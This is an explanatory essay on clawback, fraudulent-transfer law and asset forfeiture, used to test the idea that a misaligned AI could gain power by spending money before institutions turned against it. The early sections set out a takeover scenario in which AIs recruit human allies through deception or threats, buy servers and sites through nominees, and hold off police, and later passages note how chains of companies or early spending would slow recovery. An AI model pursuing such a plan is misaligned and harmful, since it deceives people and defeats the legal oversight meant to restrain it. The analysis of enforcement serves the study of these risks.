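# Clawback and forfeiture of wealth already spent or passed to others

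## The objection that spent money is out of reach

Clawback is the recovery of money or property from someone whom a wrongdoer paid, whether or not that person did anything wrong. Forfeiture is the permanent loss of ownership to the state, usually because the property came from a crime or was used in one. Courts, bankruptcy trustees and police use both, along with freezing orders and physical seizure, to undo what fraudsters and traffickers did with their money before anyone stopped them.

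These powers bear on a dispute in AI safety over whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could gain power by getting rich. Some people think money would do it little good, since money works only with other people's cooperation. Critics reply that the AI could spend the money before people stopped cooperating.

### The argument in premises

The case against the usefulness of money runs as follows:

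1. Money is a claim on other people, and it has value to its holder only while they honour it.
2. Banks, sellers and courts stop honouring claims once they see that the holder is hostile to them.
3. So a misaligned AI's money would be worth little once people saw the AI for what it was.

A critic can grant all of this and add:

4. A holder can spend the money before anyone sees it as hostile.
5. The holder then has things (buildings, machines, finished work) and not claims, and things keep working whether or not anyone honours anything.
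6. So when institutions turn against the AI, they can take away only what it has not yet spent.

Economists ordinarily treat money as a claim. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) describes it as an IOU that is special because everyone trusts that other people will accept it. In December 2013, bank deposits made up 97% of the money that the British public held. A deposit is a debt that a bank owes its customer, so a government can stop the customer spending it by giving an order to the bank.

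Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. McLeay and colleagues describe trust in whoever issued the money, and they present money as a remedy for the lack of trust between people who trade. The Bank of England's *Why does money depend on trust?* likewise traces confidence in banknotes to their single, trusted source. A seller can accept a banknote without knowing anything about the buyer. So a hostile holder's money loses its value only if somebody identifies the holder and tells banks and sellers to refuse the money.

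Even then, the result may be a discount rather than a total loss. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* describes a case in which an AI that cost a trillion dollars to produce sells its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to one of its developer's competitors. The paper notes that legal action against pirated technology and distrust of a rogue AI could both reduce the competitor's market share. That would presumably lower the price the competitor would pay. But a competitor in a country that the original developer cannot supply might find new customers there.

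Economics also supports the distinction between claims and things. In McLeay and colleagues' account, every financial asset is someone else's debt, whereas a house or a machine is a claim on nobody. If everyone pooled their assets and debts, the financial assets, including money, would cancel out, and the houses, land and machinery would remain. But the owner of a machine still depends on the cooperation of many others, from the land registry to the power company, and legal orders reach things as well as bank balances. The freezing rules of OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, cover goods, ships and real estate as well as money and shares. Spending the money does change how much effort enforcement takes, because a bank can obey a freezing order by declining to make payments, while someone has to cut the power to a building full of servers or go in and switch them off.

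### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, set out a detailed version of this objection in his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He was answering a slightly different doubt, that people could always unplug a dangerous AI, but his answer depends on money turning into property.

The post is about whether AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat people if they coordinated against them. Their wealth would come from their numbers. By Karnofsky's figures, training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid engineer or trader, and the copies could spend their earnings on more hardware.

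To avoid being unplugged, the AIs would acquire secure property and servers, and Karnofsky thinks a relatively modest amount could be enough. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. They could give these allies valuable technology or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy a site. An AI might also sign contracts digitally and wire the funds without any ally. Because the resulting headquarters "would officially be human property", the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. The AIs could then expand the site, buying computing power and building factories, until they had enough allies and destructive potential that governments would hesitate to attack it.

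An AI would probably need the human owner anyway. *Consider granting AIs freedom* lists owning property and entering contracts among the freedoms AIs might have to ask people for, and predicts that people would see such moves as dangerous. But putting property in a human's name protects it only until investigators find the link to the AI. Enforcement bodies are used to looking behind such arrangements. OFAC's freezing rules cover any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if the company appears on no list. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, holds that a nominee director, who runs a company on someone else's instructions, is never its real owner. Unlike the AI, a human owner is also someone police can question and a court can punish.

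However, no court order will recover the site if it can hold off the police by force. Karnofsky's scenario therefore depends heavily on how long the AI can go on buying before anyone notices, which is more a question of detection than of property law.

### Where $100 million goes

The objection is most persuasive when the money buys something durable. "Spent" covers at least four situations: the spender still holds an asset, a seller now holds the money, the spender has given the money away, or the spender has already used the services it paid for.

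Suppose an AI acts through a company that a human ally owns, and the company spends $100 million before anyone suspects anything. It buys a warehouse full of servers, pays a manufacturer in advance for cooling equipment, gives some money away, and spends the rest on a year of rented computing and engineers' wages to train a new AI model.

| Spending | Who now has the money | What the spender has |
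|---|---|---|
| $40 million on the warehouse and servers | The previous owner | The warehouse and servers |
| $25 million on cooling equipment, not yet delivered | The manufacturer | A promise of delivery |
| $15 million in gifts | The ally's relatives and a political campaign | Goodwill, perhaps influence |
| $20 million on rented computing and wages | The computing firm and the engineers | The trained model |

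None of the $100 million has disappeared. It has passed to other people, most of whom have names, addresses and bank accounts.

The critic has the warehouse in mind, since the AI has full use of it. But the warehouse is also the easiest part to take once somebody knows about it, because a building cannot move. The prepaid equipment barely supports the objection. Until delivery, the company holds a claim on the manufacturer, just as it held a claim on the bank when the money was there, and a manufacturer that learns who the customer is can refuse to ship. After delivery, the manufacturer has the cash and the warehouse has the equipment, so a court that takes back the cash leaves the equipment running.

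The recipients of the gifts hold the whole value and gave nothing for it, so they seem to have the weakest case for keeping it. A campaign may well have spent its share by election day, though. The $20 million for computing and wages is the hardest part to undo. The engineers and the computing firm have the money or have spent it, and nobody can hand back a year of work. Only the model lasts, and the company can copy it to other machines.

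A bankruptcy trustee, the person appointed to collect a failed or fraudulent firm's property, does so for the people the firm owes. To them, $40 million from the warehouse's previous owner is as good as the warehouse. But recovering that money wouldn't disarm an AI, which would still have its servers. Suits against people who took the money would help with disarming an AI mainly by giving sellers a reason to ask who is really buying before they sell.

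### Clawback, freezing, seizure and forfeiture

Legal remedies differ in whom they target and how they affect ownership. Clawback targets the recipient. Under section 550 of the US Bankruptcy Code, reproduced by FindLaw, a trustee may recover property the debtor transferred, or its value if the court so orders, from the first recipient, whoever the transfer was meant to benefit, or later recipients. A court must first find grounds for undoing the transfer. One ground is that the debtor intended to "hinder, delay or defraud" a creditor, which the American Bankruptcy Institute describes in connection with Ponzi schemes (frauds that pay earlier investors with later investors' money).

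That ground concerns the payer's intent, so an innocent recipient can still be sued. Whether this is fair is unsettled. In *Righting Others' Wrongs*, Sepinwall asks whether people who innocently benefit from a wrong owe its victims anything. Irving Picard, the trustee for the victims of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, has sued on the basis that they do.

Freezing bars an owner from using or selling property but, unlike forfeiture, does not end ownership. OFAC calls this "blocking" and specifies that blocked property is frozen and "not seized". The ban takes effect immediately, and whoever holds the property must report it to OFAC within ten business days. Seizure means taking physical control, before or after a court decides who owns the property. FATF uses physical control to distinguish seizure from freezing, and adds that seized property still belongs to its owner.

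Official definitions of "freezing" and "seizure" vary. The United Nations Convention against Corruption defines the two together as temporary measures and distinguishes them from "confiscation", which is permanent and includes forfeiture. FATF allows countries to take control of property as part of a freeze, so that the owner cannot move it. A report that a government has "seized" something may therefore mean only that the owner cannot sell it.

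Each measure would affect the warehouse differently. If the government freezes it, the ally still owns it but may not sell, lease or use it, and the servers keep running unless somebody obeys the order. If officers seize it, they control the building and can switch the servers off, but the ally is still the legal owner. If a court orders forfeiture, the state owns the building and the machines and can sell them or keep them switched off. A clawback suit would normally seek the $40 million from the previous owner and leave the warehouse with the ally. But if the company had given the warehouse to the ally's brother, a trustee could sue him for the building or its value.

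### Four questions

Authorities may have these powers without always using them successfully. The FATF describes asset recovery as a long process that includes identifying and tracing property, freezing, seizing and confiscating it, and selling or returning it. Its *Asset Recovery Guidance Best Practices* (2025) reports that countries had been confiscating only a small percentage of criminal proceeds worldwide. That figure includes many criminals whom nobody was pursuing very hard, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to one notorious target. It is still a good reason not to assume that authorities collect everything the law entitles them to.

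How much the objection is worth depends on four questions:

1. Can a court reverse the payment? In the example this concerns the money that the warehouse's previous owner, the manufacturer, the relatives, the campaign, the engineers and the computing firm received. Some of them gave fair value for it and some gave nothing.
2. Can the state take the thing that the money bought? The warehouse and its servers are the obvious targets, but forfeiture usually needs a crime, and the AI may have earned its money honestly.
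3. Does recovery come in time? A bank can stop payments on the day it receives an order, while suits against recipients can last for years, as the Madoff trustee's have. An AI that needs its servers for six months loses little if the state takes them in the seventh.
4. Does the effect of the spending survive the recovery? The state could take the warehouse and a trustee could win back every dollar of the gifts, and there might still be a copy of the trained model on a machine that nobody has found.

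## How a court takes back a payment

A court can make someone return a payment if the payer meant it to keep money away from creditors, the people the payer owes, or gave the money away while unable to cover their debts. Lawyers call such a payment a fraudulent or voidable transfer, and the recipient a transferee. The rule exists to protect creditors, which limits its use against an AI, since nobody can sue under it to recover money from the people the AI's company paid unless somebody has a claim against the company.

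### From the statute of 1571 to the Bankruptcy Code

The modern rule descends from an English statute of 1571. Debtors would sell their property cheaply to friends or relatives who promised to sell it back. They would then move to a sanctuary, such as a church, where the king's officers could not reach them, and wait for their creditors to give up or settle for less. Parliament made a transfer void against creditors if its purpose was to delay, hinder or defraud them. The statute protected recipients who had given good value honestly and without knowing of the fraud.

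In Twyne's Case (1601), the court of Star Chamber applied the statute to a transfer of sheep. Pierce, a farmer, owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor, who sued him. While the suit was pending, Pierce transferred his sheep to Twyne to settle the £400 debt, but he went on marking and shearing them. When the sheriff came to collect the sheep for the other creditor, Twyne and his friends resisted.

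Twyne had given real value, because Pierce owed him the money. The judges still found the transfer fraudulent and listed the signs of fraud. Pierce had handed over everything, including his clothes, but kept using the property. He had acted in secret while a lawsuit against him was pending. Twyne was in effect holding the goods on trust for Pierce. The judges also thought it odd that the deed declared that the parties were acting honestly.

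Debtors rarely admit that they meant to cheat their creditors, so courts still look for signs of that intent, now called badges of fraud. A company that secretly gave its warehouse to its owner's brother and kept running the servers inside would show several of these signs.

American states adopted their own versions of the Elizabethan statute after independence. A uniform act followed in 1918 and another in 1984. In 2014 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, amended the 1984 act and renamed it the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. The new name is more accurate, since a court can undo a gift from an honest person who was insolvent, but some states keep the old one. Bankruptcy trustees have a similar power under section 548 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. A Senate report printed with the section on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, traces its history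 to the statute of Elizabeth.

### The two grounds

A trustee can rely on either of two grounds under section 548. One is actual fraud, which means the debtor made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor. Intent to hinder or delay is enough, so planning to pay everybody eventually is not a defense. The creditor can also be someone the debtor came to owe only after the transfer, so a person who empties a company is not protected by having done so before defrauding its customers.

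The other ground is constructive fraud, which despite its name requires no dishonesty. The trustee must show that the debtor received less than "a reasonably equivalent value" in exchange, and that at least one of these was true:

- the debtor was insolvent, or became insolvent because of the transfer;
- the transfer left the debtor with unreasonably little capital for its business;
- the debtor intended or expected to run up debts it could not pay;
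- the transfer benefited an insider, such as a director, under an employment contract and outside the ordinary course of business.

A debtor is insolvent, roughly, when its debts exceed the fair value of its assets. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million and debts of $7 million. If it gives away $2 million, it still has enough to pay everyone. If it gives away $4 million, it has $6 million left, which is less than it owes, and a trustee can try to undo the whole gift.

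"Value" includes paying off a debt as well as handing over property. A company that repays a genuine $1 million loan has $1 million less in the bank but also owes $1 million less. A promise to support the debtor or a relative in the future does not count as value.

According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, a trustee must prove insolvency on the balance of probabilities but must prove intent to defraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. So when an insolvent company has made an outright gift, constructive fraud is usually easier to prove than intent to defraud.

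In the earlier example, where an ally's company spends $100 million for an AI, a court could take back the $15 million in gifts on this ground if the company was insolvent. Section 548 protects some donations to charities, generally up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, but only if the donor is a natural person, so a company's gifts would not qualify. A contribution to a political campaign would not qualify either.

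The $40 million for the warehouse is much safer from clawback. If that was a fair price, the company received reasonably equivalent value, and a claim of constructive fraud fails at the first step. A trustee would have to prove actual fraud, and an honest seller would then have a defence. The same goes for the engineers' wages and the rented computing. Fair bargains are mostly safe from fraudulent-transfer law because they do not make creditors poorer. Anything the company still owns when it goes bankrupt needs no clawback, since the trustee takes charge of it.

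All of this assumes that the company owes money it cannot pay. If it can pay everyone, its creditors have little reason to sue and there is unlikely to be a trustee. But the law defines creditors broadly. Minnesota's statute, for example, covers anyone with a right to payment, even if that right is disputed or depends on a future event. A developer whose model weights the AI had stolen, or people the AI had injured, might well qualify.

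### The Ponzi presumption

Proving intent or insolvency separately for each payment is slow when a fraudster has made thousands, so federal courts developed a shortcut for Ponzi schemes. Once a trustee shows that the debtor ran such a scheme and made a payment to further it, the court presumes that the debtor intended to defraud and was insolvent. It also presumes that the debtor received no reasonably equivalent value for any "profit", meaning anything paid to investors beyond what they put in.

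The reasoning fits the simplest kind of scheme. Charles Ponzi promised Boston investors a 50% return in 90 days. An operator who takes $100 on those terms, and has no real business, needs $150 from a new investor to keep the promise, and that investor then expects $225. Each payment uses up money that belongs to later investors and only delays the scheme's collapse.

The leading decision against the shortcut is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Finn v. Alliance Bank* (2015). First United Funding made loans and sold shares in them to banks. In 2002 it began selling shares that added up to more than the loans were worth, and shares in loans that did not exist. The scheme collapsed in 2009, and a court appointed a receiver, who does much the same job as a bankruptcy trustee. The receiver sued banks that had profited.

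Alliance Bank had bought into a $3.18 million loan that was entirely real. First United paid it about $4.3 million over the life of the loan. Relying on the presumption, the trial court ordered Alliance to hand over its profit of $1,235,388. The Minnesota Supreme Court ordered judgment for the bank instead, and rejected every part of the presumption under state law:

- **Intent.** The legislature had listed badges of fraud and made none of them conclusive. A judge may infer from a Ponzi scheme that a payment was fraudulent, but the recipient must have the chance to show otherwise.
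- **Insolvency.** A business can start honestly and turn to fraud later, or have sound operations alongside the fraud. The receiver must therefore show that it was in financial trouble when it made the payment in question.
- **Value.** Paying a debt counts as value. First United had a contractual duty to pass on the borrower's interest to Alliance, at a rate that nobody disputed was commercially reasonable.

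The judges also disagreed with the federal courts about the purpose of fraudulent-transfer law. The federal courts had defended the presumption partly as a way to share losses fairly between investors who got out early and those who got out too late. In the Minnesota court's view, the law is meant to stop debtors from putting property out of their creditors' reach, and is not normally a way to decide which honest creditor should be paid first. Bankruptcy law has separate rules on preferences, which are payments that favour one creditor over others shortly before bankruptcy.

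Later courts have disagreed about how far the decision goes. A federal appeals court followed it in upholding the dismissal of a $250 million suit against two banks, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2018). But the American Bankruptcy Institute described how a bankruptcy judge read the decision more narrowly after the collapse of Tom Petters's businesses, where the trustee had sued hundreds of recipients.

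*Finn* is persuasive on its facts, because Alliance's profit came from a real borrower. It is less persuasive for a scheme like Ponzi's own, which never had a real source of income. If an AI made its money by trading or writing software, the presumption would not help a trustee anyway, and the trustee would have to prove the case one payment at a time, as the Minnesota judges required.

### How far back a trustee can go

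A court may undo a transfer that the debtor made within a set period before the bankruptcy, called the look-back period. Under section 548, this period is the two years before the bankruptcy petition. It was one year until Congress changed the law in 2005.

That would make many transfers unrecoverable, but section 544 of the Code lets a trustee use the rights that an actual creditor has under state law. Most states have adopted a uniform act, and the usual period is four years, though some are longer. In *Finn*, the receiver had six years to sue for actual fraud, starting only when the victims discovered the facts. The Internal Revenue Service can have ten years to recover transfers made by someone who owes tax, and bankruptcy courts have disagreed over whether a trustee may use that period too. Section 548 itself allows ten years when debtors intending to defraud creditors put property into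 a trust for their own benefit.

The trustee must also sue in time, normally within two years after the order that opens the bankruptcy case, as the court explained in *Goldberg v. Craig (In Re Hydro-Action, Inc.)*. If the first trustee takes office within those two years, the trustee gets at least one year from the appointment. Nobody can sue after the case has closed. Once a court has undone a transfer, the trustee has a further year to sue to recover the money, though trustees commonly ask the court to undo the transfer and order repayment in the same lawsuit.

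The two limits add up. Suppose a company makes a gift on 1 March 2022 and files for bankruptcy on 1 February 2026. The gift is too old for section 548 but falls within a four-year state period. The trustee can sue until 1 February 2028, almost six years after the gift, and the recipient may have to wait several more years for the result. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, is still suing its rival Binance over a 2021 deal between them. A Delaware bankruptcy judge has let the $1.76 billion claim continue but cut parts of the case, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*.

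Spending early does protect the recipient here, because a trustee often can't recover a gift made five years before anyone suspected the giver. Creditors can help themselves by acting quickly. They can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy, and the look-back period then runs back from the date of their petition.

English law now deals with these cases mainly under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986. A court can undo a gift, or a sale at a significant undervalue, if the debtor's purpose was to put assets beyond the reach of someone who has or might later make a claim. The debtor need not be insolvent, and a victim can go to court without waiting for a bankruptcy. There is no fixed look-back period, although the general time limits for lawsuits apply. Section 423 is broader than section 548 in these respects, but the claimant must prove both the undervalue and the purpose, whereas an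 American trustee can succeed on intent alone. A purchase at full price therefore falls outside section 423 whatever the buyer's motives. The UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that the section can apply when debtors arrange for companies they own to give away the companies' property, which makes it harder for debtors to avoid section 423 by holding their assets through a company.

### Following the money from one recipient to the next

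Once a court has undone a transfer, the trustee can use section 550 to recover from the first recipient (the initial transferee), later recipients (subsequent transferees) or the person who was meant to benefit, who may never have received the money. If a debtor pays off his sister's mortgage, for example, the bank is the initial transferee and the sister is the person who benefits. The section's drafters changed the wording so that a trustee could pursue the person meant to benefit as well as the initial transferee, according to their note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010).

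Suppose a company has $5 million in assets and $8 million in debts. It gives $3 million to its owner's sister, who keeps $600,000 and gives the other $2.4 million to a property company that her husband runs. The property company buys a building from a stranger for a fair price of $2.4 million. Ten months after its gift to the sister, the first company goes bankrupt.

The gift reduced what the creditors could expect from about 62 cents to 25 cents for each dollar they were owed. The trustee can undo it as constructive fraud, without proving anyone's intent, because the company was insolvent and got nothing in return.

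| Recipient | Amount received | Most the trustee can claim |
|---|---|---|
| The sister | $3 million | $3 million |
| The husband's company | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| The seller of the building | $2.4 million | Nothing, if the seller was honest and knew nothing |

The sister owes the full $3 million even though she gave most of it away. Saying that she was only following instructions might not help her. In *Cheri Whitlock v. John Lowe* (2019), a woman deposited a $275,000 cheque made out to her and then sent money on to others. The bankruptcy court treated her as the initial transferee because she controlled the account and no evidence showed that she had a legal duty to obey the person directing her.

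The amounts in the table total more than $3 million, but the trustee can collect the $3 million only once, because section 550 allows "only a single satisfaction" (FindLaw). If the husband's company sells the building and pays $2.4 million, the sister owes the remaining $600,000. If she pays the full $3 million, the trustee can take nothing from the company, which keeps the building. If she has no money and the building is now worth only $2 million, the trustee may have to accept $1 million less than the full amount.

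A trustee is entitled to only one satisfaction, and courts have had to decide what that means. Dykhouse (2019), in *When Has A Trustee Exhausted His Section 550 “Single Satisfaction”?*, asked whether the limit applies to the number of recoveries or the total amount. In the case he discussed, a trustee had removed an unauthorised mortgage from a property and then sued someone who had received money from the loan. The appeals court allowed both steps. The total recovery may not exceed the value of what the debtor transferred, according to Mondaq's summary of the rule, but the trustee can collect it in more than one piece. Another appeals court ruled in December 2019 that a trustee could not recover money again after it had been returned, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 550*, a digest of decisions.

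It is less clear whether the trustee could take the building itself. Section 550 allows recovery of "the property transferred" or its value, and the debtor transferred cash. The natural result is a judgment for $2.4 million against the husband's company, which may have to sell the building to pay it. The judgment would stay at $2.4 million even if the building had risen in value to $3.2 million. But to support a claim to the building, the trustee could cite a Kansas bankruptcy ruling, listed in the same digest, that let a trustee recover the proceeds of fraudulently transferred property.

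If the debtor had owned the building and given it to the sister, the trustee could ask for it back, but section 550 protects honest recipients who have improved a property. Say the sister acted in good faith and spent $200,000 on a new roof, which added $150,000 to the building's value. She can claim the smaller figure, $150,000, and the building secures her claim. If she also made $80,000 in profit from renting it out, the law subtracts that from her costs, leaving $120,000, which is now the smaller figure and the most she can claim.

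An AI could make the chain much longer at little cost by passing money through dozens of companies. The extra companies alone would not defeat section 550, since each one that gave nothing in return remains liable, but they would make the trustee's job slower and more expensive. In practice, a chain ends when the money reaches an honest stranger who sells something at a fair price. The trustee then has to look at what the last company bought.

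### The Traders Domain suits

The effort to recover payments from the Traders Domain, a failed trading business, shows how this process works. The CFTC (2024), the US regulator of futures and commodity trading, accused the business and its promoters of running a $280 million Ponzi scheme. More than 2,000 customers had deposited at least $283 million, supposedly to trade gold against the dollar. Withdrawals began to fail in autumn 2022. A judge froze the defendants' assets on 3 October 2024, and a court appointed a receiver the same month.

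On 22 July 2026 the receiver for the alleged Traders Domain Ponzi scheme sued eleven defendants in Texas for what he called "false profits" (Romero, 2026, *Receiver sues to recover alleged Traders Domain Ponzi profits*). He argues under the Texas version of the uniform act that they received investors' money without giving equal value for it, but he does not accuse them of running the scheme. He attributes $5.6 million to one defendant, about $2.5 million to a consulting trust and about $1.2 million to a technology company. Another defendant allegedly took out $96,340 more than he had paid in. The receiver had asked the defendants in writing for the money and says they ignored him. He wants money judgments and, if necessary, a constructive trust, which is an order treating the defendants as holding the funds for the people entitled to them. No court had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

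In an earlier round of suits, filed in October 2025, one defendant had allegedly received luxury watches worth more than $365,000 from a friend who promoted the scheme, and another had allegedly received $4.59 million through two family trusts. BehindMLM, a blog that follows pyramid and Ponzi schemes, tracks the suits in *The Traders Domain Receiver files clawback lawsuits*. The trusts' beneficiary settled in May 2026 on undisclosed terms. The receiver won a $215,000 default judgment against a company, but a court dismissed another defendant because the receiver had not served them with the lawsuit. The suit over the watches is set for trial on 14 December 2026, and a suit against recipients in Britain is due for trial in March 2027.

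Many recipients have settled for less than they received. BehindMLM's *12 The Traders Domain net-winners settle with Receiver* (2026) lists twelve agreements that a court approved in January 2026. Four investors agreed to return everything the receiver sought. One recipient agreed to pay $1.45 million out of $3 million, and another agreed to pay $15,000 out of $80,000. One alleged promoter's mother helped sell a property he had transferred to her, and agreed to give up five of his vehicles and her interest in two apartments.

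By then, clawback had brought in just over $2.8 million, about 1% of what customers had deposited. That total predates the Texas suit and the settlement with the trusts. It also doesn't subtract legal fees, and the receiver's law firm may keep between 25% and 40% of what it recovers. At those rates, the $1.45 million settlement would leave victims with between $870,000 and $1.09 million.

Meanwhile the receiver was still trying to stop new spending. In May 2026, nineteen months after the judge's freezing order, he asked for sanctions against a trader whom he accused of using $3.4 million from an entity that should have been under the receiver's control (Bolado, 2026, *Sanctions Sought For Trader Accused Of Using Frozen Funds*).

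## Which recipients may keep the money

A recipient who gave fair value and had no reason to suspect the payment can normally keep it, even if the payer was a thief or a fraudster. Lawyers call this defence good faith for value. It covers most ordinary sellers, so they would keep most of what an AI's company paid for goods and services on the open market.

### The innkeeper and the stolen banknote

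In December 1756 William Finney posted a Bank of England note for £21 10s, payable to him or to whoever held it. A thief took it from the mail and, according to *From Contracts to Money* (2006), used it to pay for lodging with an innkeeper named Miller, who knew nothing of the theft. When Miller took the note to the Bank, a clerk named Race refused to pay, and Miller sued him.

Lord Mansfield held in *Miller v Race* (1758) that the owner of stolen money can't recover it from someone who took it honestly and gave something valuable for it. Until the money reaches such a person, the owner can still sue for it. The argument against Miller, who held a stolen banknote, was that he could have "no right by the assignment of a robber", as reproduced in vLex's *Miller v Race*. That argument would have worked for most property, since the buyer of a stolen horse usually doesn't become its owner, however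 honest the buyer is. But Mansfield treated the banknote as currency.

The law treats stolen money differently from stolen goods. If an AI stole $40 million and used it to buy a warehouse, an honest seller could keep the money. But if it stole $40 million worth of computer chips and sold them, the owner could ordinarily take the chips back from the buyer.

### Good faith for value

The Bankruptcy Code has two versions of the defence. Section 548(c) lets an initial transferee who took a payment for value and in good faith keep it, but only up to the value given. Section 550(b) gives a complete defence to a subsequent transferee who gave value in good faith, without knowing that a court could undo the original transfer.

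Suppose a company that means to cheat its creditors pays an honest, unsuspecting seller $10 million for machinery worth $7 million. As the initial transferee, the seller keeps $7 million and may have to return the other $3 million. If the company instead gives the $10 million to its owner's brother, who buys the same machinery at the same price, the seller is a subsequent transferee and can keep the whole amount, although such a high price might be a reason for suspicion. The brother gave the company nothing in return, so he still owes $10 million.

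The Senate report on the Code explains that the good-faith requirement in the second version is meant to stop recipients from "washing" property by passing it to an innocent person and then getting it back.

### What Citibank should have suspected

Courts have to decide whether a recipient's dishonesty, carelessness or mere bad luck defeats the defence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave a leading decision on this question in *In re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2021), often called *Picard v. Citibank*.

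Citibank lent money to a fund that invested with Madoff. The fund repaid at least $343 million between June 2005 and March 2008, and Irving Picard, the Madoff trustee, wants that money back. He alleges that Citi's staff could not verify that Madoff's customers had any assets in their accounts, or find evidence of the options trades Madoff reported. An analysis in March 2005 showed returns that appeared statistically impossible under Madoff's stated strategy. Leon Gross, a managing director, concluded that "either the returns are not the returns or the strategy is not the strategy". Citi then refused to renew the loan deal without a contract term protecting it against fraud at Madoff's firm, and turned down another deal that lacked such a term.

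The trial judge had held that Picard must show wilful blindness. That would mean that Citi saw a high probability of fraud and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Second Circuit disagreed and adopted a lower standard, called inquiry notice, which other federal appeals courts already used. A judge applying it works through three steps:

1. Establish what the recipient actually knew.
2. Decide whether those facts would have led a reasonable person in the same position to investigate.
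3. Decide whether a diligent investigation would have uncovered the fraud.

Only the first step depends on the particular recipient's state of mind. But it limits the other two, because someone who knew of nothing suspicious has no duty to investigate. A seller doesn't have to check every customer's past in case one is a criminal.

The court also held that the recipient must raise and prove good faith. A trustee need not first show bad faith, which would be hard to do without seeing the recipient's emails. Together the two holdings revived about 90 of Picard's lawsuits, according to the ABI. The court did not decide whether Citi had acted in good faith. *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026) still listed the Citibank suit under litigation, eighteen years after the last payment.

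Judge Menashi agreed with the result but thought it looked odd, since Citibank had only received what the fund owed it. Normally a creditor may accept repayment of a real debt even when it knows that the debtor cannot pay everyone. A trustee can undo such a payment as a preference only if the debtor made it shortly before bankruptcy, usually within 90 days. The payment to Citibank counted as a fraudulent transfer because of the Ponzi presumption, which nobody in the case had challenged. If an AI's company was not a Ponzi scheme, a bank that grew suspicious of it and accepted repayment of a genuine loan would therefore be in a stronger position than Citibank.

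### Golf advertising for a Ponzi scheme

To keep the money, a recipient must have acted in good faith and given value for it. Courts disagree about whether honest work for a fraudulent business counts as value, and they reached both conclusions in one suit over television advertising.

Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua was a Ponzi scheme that sold certificates of deposit with unusually high returns. The fraud ran for nearly two decades and took in more than $7 billion. In 2005 Stanford's group began looking for wealthy customers among sports audiences and became the title sponsor of a professional golf tournament in Memphis. The Golf Channel, which broadcast the tournament, offered the group an advertising package.

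Under a two-year contract signed in October 2006, the channel ran 682 Stanford commercials a year. It also showed the group's logo during the Memphis tournament and named Stanford as a sponsor of its US Open coverage. Stanford paid about $5.9 million. In February 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed the fraud, and a court appointed Ralph Janvey as receiver. He sued the channel in 2011 for the full amount.

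In *Janvey v. Golf Channel* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ordered the Golf Channel to pay back everything it had received for advertising a Ponzi scheme. The trial judge had let it keep the money. The channel had charged a market price and delivered what it promised, and nobody disputed on appeal that it had acted in good faith. But Judge Elrod measured the advertising's value by what it was worth to the scheme's creditors. Each new investor in a Ponzi scheme is another person it can never honestly repay, so advertising that attracted investors left the existing creditors worse off, however good the advertisements were.

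Elrod accepted that a debtor can get value from something it uses up. An electricity company might show, for example, that its service had kept a Ponzi operator's building from deteriorating, leaving creditors more to sell. But the Golf Channel had offered evidence only of the market value of its airtime, and Elrod found nothing in the Texas statute that exempted ordinary suppliers.

Golf Channel asked the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that the Texas Supreme Court might read the state's statute differently. In a second *Janvey v. Golf Channel* ruling (2015), the Fifth Circuit withdrew the decision and asked the Texas court to interpret the statute.

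In *Janvey v. Golf Channel*, Justice Guzman (2016) wrote for the Texas Supreme Court that the advertising counted as value. A recipient meets the value requirement if it fully performed a lawful, arm's-length contract at a market price, what it supplied had objective value at the time, and the deal was part of its ordinary business. The buyer's plans for the goods or services don't affect their value.

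Guzman worried that if value meant something creditors could later sell, the water company, office-supply shop and cleaners that served Stanford would all have given no value, and the statute's protection for honest recipients would rarely help anyone who sold services. She also pointed to an inconsistency in the Fifth Circuit's decisions. The court had let Stanford's investors keep repayments of their original investments because each repayment cancelled a debt. Paying the Golf Channel for its advertisements also cancelled a debt, since the channel would have had a claim if Stanford had not paid.

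The Fifth Circuit's final *Janvey v. Golf Channel* ruling (2016) let the channel keep the $5.9 million. But the judges applied the Texas Supreme Court's answer only to the Texas statute, which has an unusual definition of value based on the market. They kept their narrower view for section 548(c) of the Bankruptcy Code and for other states' laws. On the same facts, a supplier might therefore defeat a claim under Texas law but lose to one under federal law. The Eleventh Circuit is closer to the Texas view. Guzman cited its decision that an employee of a Ponzi scheme could try to defend her pay, even though the scheme had calculated it as a share of gross profits.

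The advertising did make creditors poorer, as Elrod said, but so does much honest spending by an insolvent company. The defence exists to protect the recipient, who usually can't tell what the customer's accounts will look like years later, so Guzman's approach seems to suit it better.

The disagreement would matter less for an AI's company with a real source of income. In the $100 million example, the company got a trained model that creditors might be able to sell, so the engineers and the computing firm would have a good argument for keeping the money even on Elrod's view. If the company were a fraud and the engineers had built software to find more victims, a trustee suing under federal law in Texas would have a better chance of recovering it.

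### Payments for securities

Some recipients may keep money without having given fair value. Section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, known as the securities safe harbour, protects several kinds of transfer, including "settlement payments" to banks and other financial institutions in connection with securities contracts. It is meant to stop one firm's failure from unsettling completed trades throughout the market.

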